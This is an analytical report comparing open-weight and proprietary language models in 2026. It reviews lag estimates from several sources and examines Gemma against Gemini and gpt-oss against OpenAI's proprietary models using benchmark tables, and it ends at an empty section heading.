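Most published estimates compare the best open-weight model from any company with the best proprietary models, whether or not they belong to the same family. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best proprietary model was not significantly better. Open models lagged by an average of four months and scored an average of 8 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

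The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and re-estimated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older proprietary model in at least 5% of these samples. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Under the 5% rule, it could still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

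In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

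AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. A complete attack on one of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These results gave AISI its estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step network than the estimate suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when it was new. AISI puts less weight on the networks because it has only a few of them. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, since it made no special effort to get the models to perform at their best.

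Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it finishes half the time. Mozilla fitted growth curves to the horizons of open and proprietary models and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Proprietary horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months they grew by a factor of

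$$2^{4.4/5.5} = 2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

At any given time, the best proprietary model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction of METR's method.

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models, released its autumn report, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. According to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the report puts the lag at two to five months, based on a combined ranking called AI World.

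Raschka compared models on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, had a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier.

| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
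| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 edition | About 4.4 months |
| 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report | General ability, combined ranking | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or about 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test explains part of the spread. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems can do well on some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. The lag also varies between tests. 凤凰网 reports that two open models solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same agent software, while the leading model solved 74%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored below 10%. Some of that difference may come from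 size, since Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a quarter as much computation to train its earlier V4-Flash as it did for V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor the model it matched had changed. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waiting periods, so it tends to be longer than a lag measured on release day.

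A short lag can also go with a large gap, as it did for hacking in 2026. In April, two proprietary models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months in hacking. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, perhaps because the April jumps are harder to match. But the two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't prove that the lag has grown.

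Researchers disagree more about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first proprietary model halved with each new era. Epoch AI put the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, a slight increase. Both findings can be right, because open developers may be getting faster at matching the model that starts an era while proprietary developers have already moved on to better ones.

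Extrapolating growth rates is a weak way to forecast when open models will catch up. Mozilla found that open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for proprietary ones, and if those rates continued, the lag would disappear in about 11 months. Dborin (2026) made a similar projection in June 2026, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by extending the trend of the Intelligence Index to get a lag of zero on the date in the title. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. Open models had plainly not caught up by 3 December, when Raschka's lag, based on a different index from the same firm, was 93 days.

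These estimates also have errors in both directions. Tuning for public tests makes open models look closer to proprietary ones than they are. Companies also keep some of their best proprietary models private, and a lag can be measured only from a public release, so the gap looks smaller than it is. AISI's limited effort with open models makes them look further behind than they are. Four months is a reasonable central estimate for general ability in 2026, and six or seven months is safer for hacking, but neither figure is accurate to within a month.

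### Why the industry's lag does not describe a family

The open models behind these estimates come mostly from Chinese companies, while the proprietary models come mostly from American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so Raschka's 93 days measure how long one company took to catch up with another. The best American open model on the same date, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

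Lambert and Brand (2026) surveyed about 1,500 open models by downloads, later adaptations, use and performance. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of the year were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones (summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*).

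Moonshot and its Chinese rivals may still have learned something from American models. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation and reverse engineering as ways for competitors to close the gap. But a model's owner has much more to work with than the model's text, so a rival catching up is weak evidence of how much the owner passes on to its own open models.

An industry-wide lag can leave out a family entirely because it counts only the best open model available. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 points, well below the 145.8 it gives a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released 11 days earlier. The best open score would have been the same if OpenAI had released no open model that month. Gemma 4's largest model has no score in the May 2026 table, so the four-month estimate does not measure what that model gained from Gemini.

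The two kinds of lag also have different causes. A rival needs time to work out how to match a proprietary model, whereas the company that owns the model can publish it whenever it chooses. Meta, for example, released a slightly altered Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after it began selling that version. If the company builds a smaller open model instead, the result depends on how much that model can learn. The industry-wide lag is still useful for judging what a release adds to the models people can already download. Measuring transfer within a family requires scores for the company's own open and proprietary models from the same test under the same conditions.

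## Has Gemma improved along with Gemini?

Gemma has improved a great deal since 2024. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, it gained more points than Gemini did on tests of mathematics, science and programming, though it started from much lower scores. On short factual questions, its score hardly changed while Gemini's rose by 19 points. The best evidence comes from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, in which Google gave both families the same tests. Google's Gemma 4 report has no Gemini scores, so comparisons with Gemini 3 are much rougher.

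### What each generation took from Gemini

The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind introduced the family in *Gemma* (2024) with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. It described their "architectures, data, and training recipes" as inspired by Gemini. Most concretely, the models used part of Gemini's tokenizer and, like Gemini, were trained on a larger share of high-quality text towards the end of training. The team trained both models by ordinary next-token prediction, without a teacher model. To help choose the fine-tuning data, it used a larger, unnamed model to compare sample answers.

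Google introduced distillation to the Gemma family with *Gemma 2*, but only for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. It trained the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. The Gemma Team doesn't name the teacher, but it says a distillation trial on a 2-billion model was meant to mimic its "target distillation from 27B to 9B". This suggests that the 9-billion model's teacher had 27 billion parameters, like the largest Gemma 2. If it was that model, the pre-training teacher was another Gemma, not a Gemini.

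In post-training, Google scored Gemma 2's answers with a reward model "an order of magnitude larger" than the model being trained. For the 27-billion-parameter version, that would mean a reward model with hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any Gemma has had. So a large internal model probably shaped Gemma 2's behaviour, even where it had no part in pre-training.

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained all of them by distillation. It again didn't name the teacher, but a Gemini model is a much more likely candidate than it was for Gemma 2, because no earlier Gemma was larger than the largest student and the team described the post-training teacher as "large". Google also used Gemini 2.0's tokenizer and described the Gemma models as "co-designed" with Gemini, without explaining what that involved.

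The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes both pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, but doesn't mention distillation in either. The big addition is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google doesn't disclose whether the examples used to teach Gemma 4 to reason this way came from Gemini.

| Generation | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Training tokens, largest model | Sizes distilled in pre-training | Teacher | Tokenizer |
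|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 2, 7 | 6 trillion | None | None | Part of Gemini's |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2, 9, 27 | 13 trillion | 2 and 9 | Unnamed; apparently 27 billion for the 9-billion model | Gemini's |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 14 trillion | All | Unnamed | Gemini 2.0's |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 26, 31 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gemini 2.5's |

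An anonymous reader has complained about the lack of detail behind the blanks in the last row, writing on Hugging Face's page for the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that there was "almost no disclosure of any detail, unlike Gemma 3's technical report". The complaint is fair about training but too harsh about design. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives token counts for every model size, explains how the team sampled the teacher's probabilities, names the reinforcement-learning methods and includes an experiment with two teachers. The Gemma 4 report leaves out all of these training details, which are the ones that would show what came from Gemini. It does describe the architecture, the memory needs and the number of chips used for each model.

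### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

The Gemma 3 report gives scores for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 in one table, which is enough to calculate the gap at each release and the transfer ratio. The calculation below compares Gemma 2 27B with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemma 3 27B with Gemini 2.0 Pro.

| Test | Gemma 2 → Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.0 Pro | Gap, first pair | Gap, second pair | Transfer ratio |
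|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 → 89.0 | 86.5 → 91.8 | 30.9 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| HiddenMath (unpublished problems) | 14.8 → 60.3 | 52.0 → 65.2 | 37.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 → 29.7 | 34.2 → 36.0 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 46.7 → 54.4 | 54.4 → 59.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 56.9 → 67.5 | 75.8 → 79.1 | 18.9 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
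| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 34.3 → 42.4 | 59.1 → 64.7 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 1.4 |
| Global MMLU-Lite (many languages) | 68.6 → 75.1 | 80.8 → 86.5 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 → 10.0 | 24.9 → 44.3 | 15.7 | 34.3 | 0.04 |

On seven of the eight tests, the ratio is above 1 and the gap shrank. Some of these ratios are unreliable. The 5.2 for LiveCodeBench depends on a Gemini gain of only 1.8 points, and Gemini had little room left to improve on MATH. It had more room on HiddenMath, where Gemini 2.0 Pro still missed more than a third of the questions. Gemma cut its errors there by 53% and Gemini by 28%, so Gemma was catching up in mathematics.

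The table also doesn't specify which version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it used. Google upgraded the model in September 2024, three months after it released Gemma 2. If the scores belong to the upgraded version, the first gap is too large and the ratios are too high. The upgrade can't explain the low SimpleQA ratio, because using the earlier, weaker version would make Gemini's gain larger and bring the ratio even closer to zero.

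That result is consistent with the limit on how many facts a small network can store, since Gemma's size hadn't changed. Google could have made Gemini larger between generations, but it hasn't disclosed whether it did.

The lag varies just as much. On both mathematics tests, the first Gemini in the table to beat Gemma 3 27B is Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google released that model experimentally in December 2024 and fully in February 2025, so Gemma 3 was one to three months behind. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4, below the 51.0 of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model of the previous generation. The lag on that test was at least five months, and about ten if the original Gemini 1.5 Flash had already reached 42.4.

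### Was Gemma 3 comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro?

In the abstract of the same report, the Gemma Team called Gemma 3 27B "comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro across benchmarks". The report's table gives both models' scores on ten tests. Gemma 3 scored higher on the two mathematics tests, by 2.5 and 8.3 points. The two models tied on database queries, and Gemma 3 was one point behind on MMMU, a test of questions about images. On the other six tests, it trailed by between 4.5 and 8.3 points on four, by 14.9 on SimpleQA and by 16.7 on GPQA Diamond.

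Averaged over the ten tests, Gemma 3 27B scored 4.5 points below Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.1 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash. It beat Flash on seven of the ten. It would have been better described as falling between the two Gemini models.

Google's claim holds up better with human raters. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338 in March 2025, against 1302 for the upgraded Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 36-point lead means that raters would prefer Gemma about 55% of the time. The highest-rated Gemini model at that point had 1384, 46 points more than Gemma 3.

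Raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful and well written, and few of their questions resemble those in GPQA Diamond. A user could reasonably have treated Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro as equals for drafting emails, but not for graduate-level chemistry or obscure facts.

### The jump to Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). On reasoning and agent tests it improved far more than Gemma 3 had. These are the figures from Google DeepMind's model card:

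| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 89.2% | 68.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 84.3% | 41.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1% | 80.0% | 50.9 points |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo rating) | 110 | 2150 | 2,040 |
| tau2-bench (customer service with tools, average of three) | 16.2% | 76.9% | 60.7 points |

Size explains very little of this improvement, because the new model is only about 14% larger. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain the mathematics result, because Gemma 4's pre-training data ends in January 2025, a year before the 2026 competition. However, Google doesn't give a cutoff date for the post-training data.

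The thinking mode is the obvious possible explanation. Google ran Gemma 4 with thinking on, while the model card labels Gemma 3 27B "no think". All five comparisons therefore combine the effects of a better network and of reasoning at length before answering. Neither document gives Gemma 4's scores on these tests with thinking off.

The technical report does have one set of tests in which neither model used thinking, all of them about long inputs.

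| Test, thinking off | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 128,000 tokens (finding and combining details) | 66.0 | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| LOFT, 128,000 tokens (retrieving documents) | 8.6 | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| GraphWalks (following links in a long list) | 32.8 | 82.3 | 4.1 |
| MTOB, half a book (translating into a language learned from a grammar book) | 41.0 | 52.9 | 15.4 |

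Gemma 4 31B is clearly better than Gemma 3 27B even without its thinking mode, and on two of these tests the difference is very large. But Google redesigned parts of Gemma 4 specifically to handle long inputs, so these gains may not carry over to short mathematics problems.

The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, offers a better clue. It has an "effective" 2.3 billion parameters, plus large lookup tables that bring the total to about 5 billion. The Gemma Team writes that it roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. With thinking on, it beats the older model on AIME 2026 (37.5 to 20.8) and LiveCodeBench (44.0 to 29.1), and ties on GPQA Diamond. It loses on MMLU-Pro (60.0 to 67.6), where knowledge counts for more. With thinking off, it collapses on GraphWalks and falls far behind on translation. A network that small is probably not as good as Gemma 3 27B in general. Its wins are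 mostly on tests where a long chain of reasoning helps, which suggests that thinking accounts for a large part of the family's gains in mathematics and programming.

In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka points out that Google published no experiment that separates the effects of architecture, data and training on Gemma 4's scores. He guesses that the data and training recipe account for much of the improvement, since the core design changed less than the scores did. Anyone can download Gemma 4, turn thinking off and rerun the tests, which would narrow the question down but not isolate the base model. The training that taught Gemma 4 to reason also changed its weights, so some of the benefit would remain even when it answers directly.

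There is another explanation for the tau2-bench results. In this test, a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and has to call the right software functions. Google built function calling into Gemma 4 as a new feature. Gemma 3 27B scored 39.0 on the airline tasks but only 6.6 and 3.1 on the other two, so it may have been failing at the mechanics of using tools as much as at the reasoning. The reported scores can also differ between sources. On the shop tasks, the 4.5-billion-parameter model has 67.1 in the technical report and 57.5 on Google's product page, though the figures for the 31-billion model agree.

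Gemma's human ratings improved solidly, though far less than its fourfold rise in a mathematics score. On 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 on Arena and Gemma 3 27B scored 1366. That 85-point difference means raters would choose the newer model about 62% of the time.

None of this proves that the gains came from Gemini. Raschka compares Gemma 4 31B with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of similar size with no known tie to Gemini.

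| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 85.5 |

The companies reported these scores themselves, but the similarity still shows that a developer without Gemini's weights or internal data could reach the same level with a model of about the same size. Using Gemini may have helped Google reach that level sooner or at lower cost, but the scores can't show whether it did.

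### How far Gemma 4 is behind Gemini

Without Gemini scores in the Gemma 4 report, a careful comparison has to work from limits. GPQA Diamond gives a useful one. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7 when Gemma 3 came out. Since no model can score above 100, Gemini cannot have gained more than 35.3 points from there, and Gemma gained 41.9. The transfer ratio is therefore at least

$$\frac{84.3 - 42.4}{100 - 64.7} = \frac{41.9}{35.3} \approx 1.19$$

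The gap fell from 22.3 points to at most 15.7, assuming Google tested both generations in roughly the same way. Gemma 3 has the same score in both reports, which supports that assumption, except for the thinking mode. The result also fits a pattern in which the open family gets a feature that the proprietary one already had. A thinking Gemini may well have scored above 64.7 by March 2025, in which case the true ratio is even higher.

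The same method can't show whether the gap on MMLU-Pro has grown or shrunk. It was 11.6 points with Gemma 3 and could be anything up to 14.8 with Gemma 4.

In June 2026, the top model on Arena was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a rating of 1508. Gemma 4 31B was 57 points lower. No Gemini rated above Claude, so the best Gemini led Gemma by at most that much, and raters would have preferred it no more than about 58% of the time. Gemma 3 had been 46 points behind, so the gap in human preference has stayed modest, though it may have grown slightly or shrunk.

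The Gemma 4 report does not include SimpleQA, the test on which Gemma 3 did worst against Gemini, so there is no direct evidence on whether the gap in factual knowledge has grown. Bojie Li's trend for model size and factual knowledge implies that Gemma 4's extra 4 billion parameters add less than one point on his test.

Features have a clearer timetable than scores:

- **Image input.** Gemini could handle images when Google announced it in December 2023. The main Gemma models gained this ability in March 2025, about 15 months later.
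- **Thinking.** The Arena table in the Gemma 3 report includes a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash dated 21 January 2025. Gemma got a thinking mode in April 2026, more than 14 months after that.
- **Text diffusion.** Google previewed Gemini Diffusion, which drafts whole blocks of text at once rather than one token at a time, in May 2025. It released an open version in June 2026, after about 13 months.
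- **Long inputs.** Gemini 1.5 could take in more than a million tokens in 2024. The larger Gemma 4 models stop at 256,000.

On this evidence, a new kind of ability takes a little over a year to get from Gemini to Gemma, much longer than the one to three months by which Gemma 3 trailed in mathematics. Once Google has added a feature to Gemma, better training can apparently raise the scores quickly.

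### What "the same research and technology" commits Google to

At launch, Google described Gemma 4 as "built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". The headline of Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* made a stronger claim, that the models were "built off of Gemini 3", although the article mentions only "some of the same technology and research".

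Google's sentence would be true even if the two teams had shared only a tokenizer, chips and training software. It doesn't imply shared weights, a Gemini teacher, the same training data or similar performance. In 2024 the Gemma Team described the first Gemma models, which had no teacher in pre-training, as built from "the research and technology used to create Gemini models". Google has described both Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 in nearly the same words, so readers can't tell from that wording whether it distilled a model.

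The technical report offers surprisingly little support for the mention of Gemini 3. The Gemma Team credits Gemini's technology twice, for the tokenizer and for a method that keeps training going when some of the chips fail, and both times it cites the paper on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3 is not in the list of references. It may have contributed in ways that the team chose not to describe, for example through data or as a teacher model.

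Outsiders can examine Gemma's design but not Gemini's. Raschka used the public configuration files to compare Gemma 4 31B with Gemma 3 27B. He found the same basic block, the same pattern of five layers that cover a short range of text followed by one that covers the whole text, and some changes for long inputs. This shows that the two Gemma models closely resemble each other, but not whether Gemma 4 resembles Gemini 3.

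DiffusionGemma is the only recent case in which Google has named a specific Gemini project as a source. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, in *DiffusionGemma*, credit both the Gemma 4 family and "Gemini Diffusion research". SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Google started from the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and replaced its attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier text, with one that also uses the text that follows. Google therefore applied a method from Gemini to weights from Gemma. Willison (2026) writes in *DiffusionGemma* that he tried the Gemini preview a year earlier and heard nothing more about it from Google until the open release. The project appears to have reached the public as a Gemma model without first becoming a regular Gemini product.

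### Why Gemma stays small

The largest Gemma model has grown from 7 billion parameters to 27 billion and then to 31 billion. Google says it limited the size of Gemma 4 so that the models could run and be fine-tuned on hardware ranging from Android phones to developers' workstations. It says the two largest fit on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

At full precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the 31-billion-parameter model needs about 64 gigabytes, which leaves some room on the chip for the text it is processing. A 40-billion-parameter model would fill the chip with its weights alone. Compressed to roughly 4 bits per parameter, the 31-billion-parameter model needs 19.2 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming graphics card.

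This reflects Google's choice of market, not a technical barrier. Other companies publish open models 20 times as large for customers with whole servers. Google may have other reasons for not doing so, such as protecting Gemini sales, but it has not given any.

The gap between smaller and larger Gemma 4 models depends on the task. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 77.5 and the 31-billion-parameter model 89.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields, they scored 5.2 and 19.5. With web search, the larger model's score rose to 26.5. A much bigger Gemma would probably gain little on competition mathematics, where scores are already high, and more on very hard specialist questions.

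### Releases since June 2026

Google added the 12-billion-parameter size on 3 June 2026. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops that handles text, images and sound. DiffusionGemma followed a week later. Google released EmbeddingGemma 2 in October, which Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe as an open multimodal embedding model. Embedding models don't write answers but turn their input into lists of numbers for search and sorting.

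Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and announced the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, according to 石井 (2026), in *2026年10月版「Google AI Updates」最新AIニュース*. The matching version numbers can mislead buyers, because Gemma 4 is the counterpart of Gemini 3 and came out half a year before Gemini 4.

Google had not released Gemma 5 by early December. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that CellGemma, a model released at the start of that month to predict how cells respond to drugs, was still built on Gemma 4. Gemma 4 came out more than three months after Gemini 3 Pro, so a two-month wait for an open counterpart to Gemini 4 is not yet unusual.

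## How close did gpt-oss come to OpenAI's proprietary models?

gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, beat the company's older o3-mini and came close to o4-mini in mathematics, science and programming. It answered fewer factual questions correctly than o4-mini and gave more wrong answers. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later and has released many proprietary models since, but no new general-purpose open-weight model. By December 2026, gpt-oss-120b was almost 20 months behind OpenAI's proprietary models.

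### What OpenAI built

Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts. Each of the 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b has 128 small networks called experts and a router that scores them for every token. The model runs only the four highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs, counting higher-scoring experts more. Gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and also runs four at a time, so it uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights per token.

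OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description that came with the weights, explains how the larger model fits on one chip. OpenAI stored the experts' weights, which are more than 90% of the total, at 4.25 bits each. It compressed them during post-training, so the models learned to work with the less precise values.

OpenAI pre-trained the models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with a focus on science, technology, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The larger model took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, estimates the cost of that computation at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, excluding the far more expensive research behind the model.

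The launch announcement links gpt-oss's training to o3 and o4-mini. According to the model card, OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous text, especially about biological weapons, from the pre-training data. The card adds that the reinforcement-learning techniques were similar to o3's and gave gpt-oss a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. Neither document mentions distillation, so the known connections to the proprietary models are shared filters and methods.

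Readers can learn little about OpenAI's proprietary models from the published design of gpt-oss. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) calls the design "fairly standard", and a researcher quoted by thezvi thought gpt-oss might be the most standard mixture-of-experts model ever made. Some readers wondered whether OpenAI had simplified the design for the release. Thezvi concluded that the company's real advantage was in its data and training details, which it did not publish.

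### OpenAI's own comparisons

In the model card, OpenAI compares both gpt-oss models, at their highest reasoning setting, with three proprietary reasoning models: o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released in April 2025, and o3-mini, released that January.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.4 | 99.5 | 86.5* | 97.9 | 98.7 |
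| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 83.3 | 81.4 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 24.9 | 17.7 | 13.4* | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 93.4 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 85.3 |
| MMLU in 14 other languages | 88.8 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo rating) | 2706 | 2719 | 2073* | 2622 | 2516 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 69.1 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 62.4 | 60.7 |
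| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 70.4 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 54.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 59.8 | 50.1 | 37.8 | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |

*On these three tests, o3-mini worked without tools and the other models had them.

Gpt-oss-120b scored above o3-mini and below o3 on all ten tests. It beat o4-mini on four and lost on six, mostly by small margins. The 1.6-point deficit on AIME equals about half a question, since the test has 30 questions a year. The 5.7-point deficit on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software faults, is more significant.

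OpenAI made a stronger claim in its announcement, that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on Codeforces, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and tool calling, and does even better on AIME and health questions. But in the model card, published the same day, o4-mini is ahead on Codeforces, MMLU and both years of AIME. The claims about AIME and Codeforces may refer to runs without tools, for which the card has no o4-mini scores. That wouldn't explain the MMLU claim, since o4-mini leads there by three points. "Near-parity", which OpenAI uses elsewhere in the announcement, is a better description.

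Much of gpt-oss's strength in mathematics came from long reasoning. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4 on AIME 2025 at the lowest reasoning setting and 92.5 at the highest. The smaller model went from 37.1 to 91.7, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 13.3 points to 0.8. OpenAI reports that the smaller model used more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. On GPQA Diamond, more reasoning narrowed the gap only from 10.3 points to 8.6, probably because some of those questions depend on facts that the smaller model did not store.

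The average for other languages combines very different results. Gpt-oss-120b was 2.1 points behind o4-mini in Spanish, 8.4 behind in Yoruba and 9.0 behind in Swahili. It was also slightly behind o3-mini in Yoruba and Swahili. The likely reason is its mostly English training set.

gpt-oss-120b compared best with OpenAI's proprietary models on health. On HealthBench, which OpenAI created, it scored 7.5 points higher than o4-mini and only 2.2 lower than o3. But on a subset that several physicians had validated, it scored 90.0, below all three proprietary models. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model did so much better than o4-mini in medical conversations when it was slightly weaker on most tests.

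### Fewer facts and more wrong answers

OpenAI also tested the models without web access on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions, and PersonQA asks about people. The last row for each test gives the remainder, presumably the questions the model declined to answer.

| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
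| | Wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| | No answer | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| PersonQA | Correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| | Wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| | No answer | 21.1% | 31.3% | 28.3% |

OpenAI says it expected these results because smaller models know less about the world than larger ones and tend to make up more answers. It also says web browsing reduces the problem. The two open models fit this explanation, since the larger one has 5.6 times as many parameters and answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

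Size explains only part of the gap, though. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b's rate of wrong answers was 13 percentage points higher than o4-mini's. Of that difference, 5.8 points came from giving fewer correct answers and 7.2 from declining to answer less often. A small model can learn to decline questions it can't answer correctly, so the 7.2 points have more to do with training than with how much the model can store.

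OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, so outsiders cannot check whether size accounts for the gap in knowledge. Gemma 3 27B allows a rough comparison instead. It is 29% larger than gpt-oss-20b and scored 10.0 on SimpleQA in Google's own tests. Extending the trend between the two gpt-oss models gives about 8.2 for a model of that size. Size would then explain a little under half of the 3.3-point difference between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, although a trend based on two models is unreliable and the companies may have graded answers differently.

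The focus on science and programming may account for some of the rest, if it left less room for everything else. The compressed weights could also have contributed. In the experiments with invented biographies, storing weights at 4 bits cut the number of facts a model could hold by about two thirds. Gpt-oss may have lost less than that, because OpenAI continued training with the compressed weights.

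### Did the benchmarks exaggerate?

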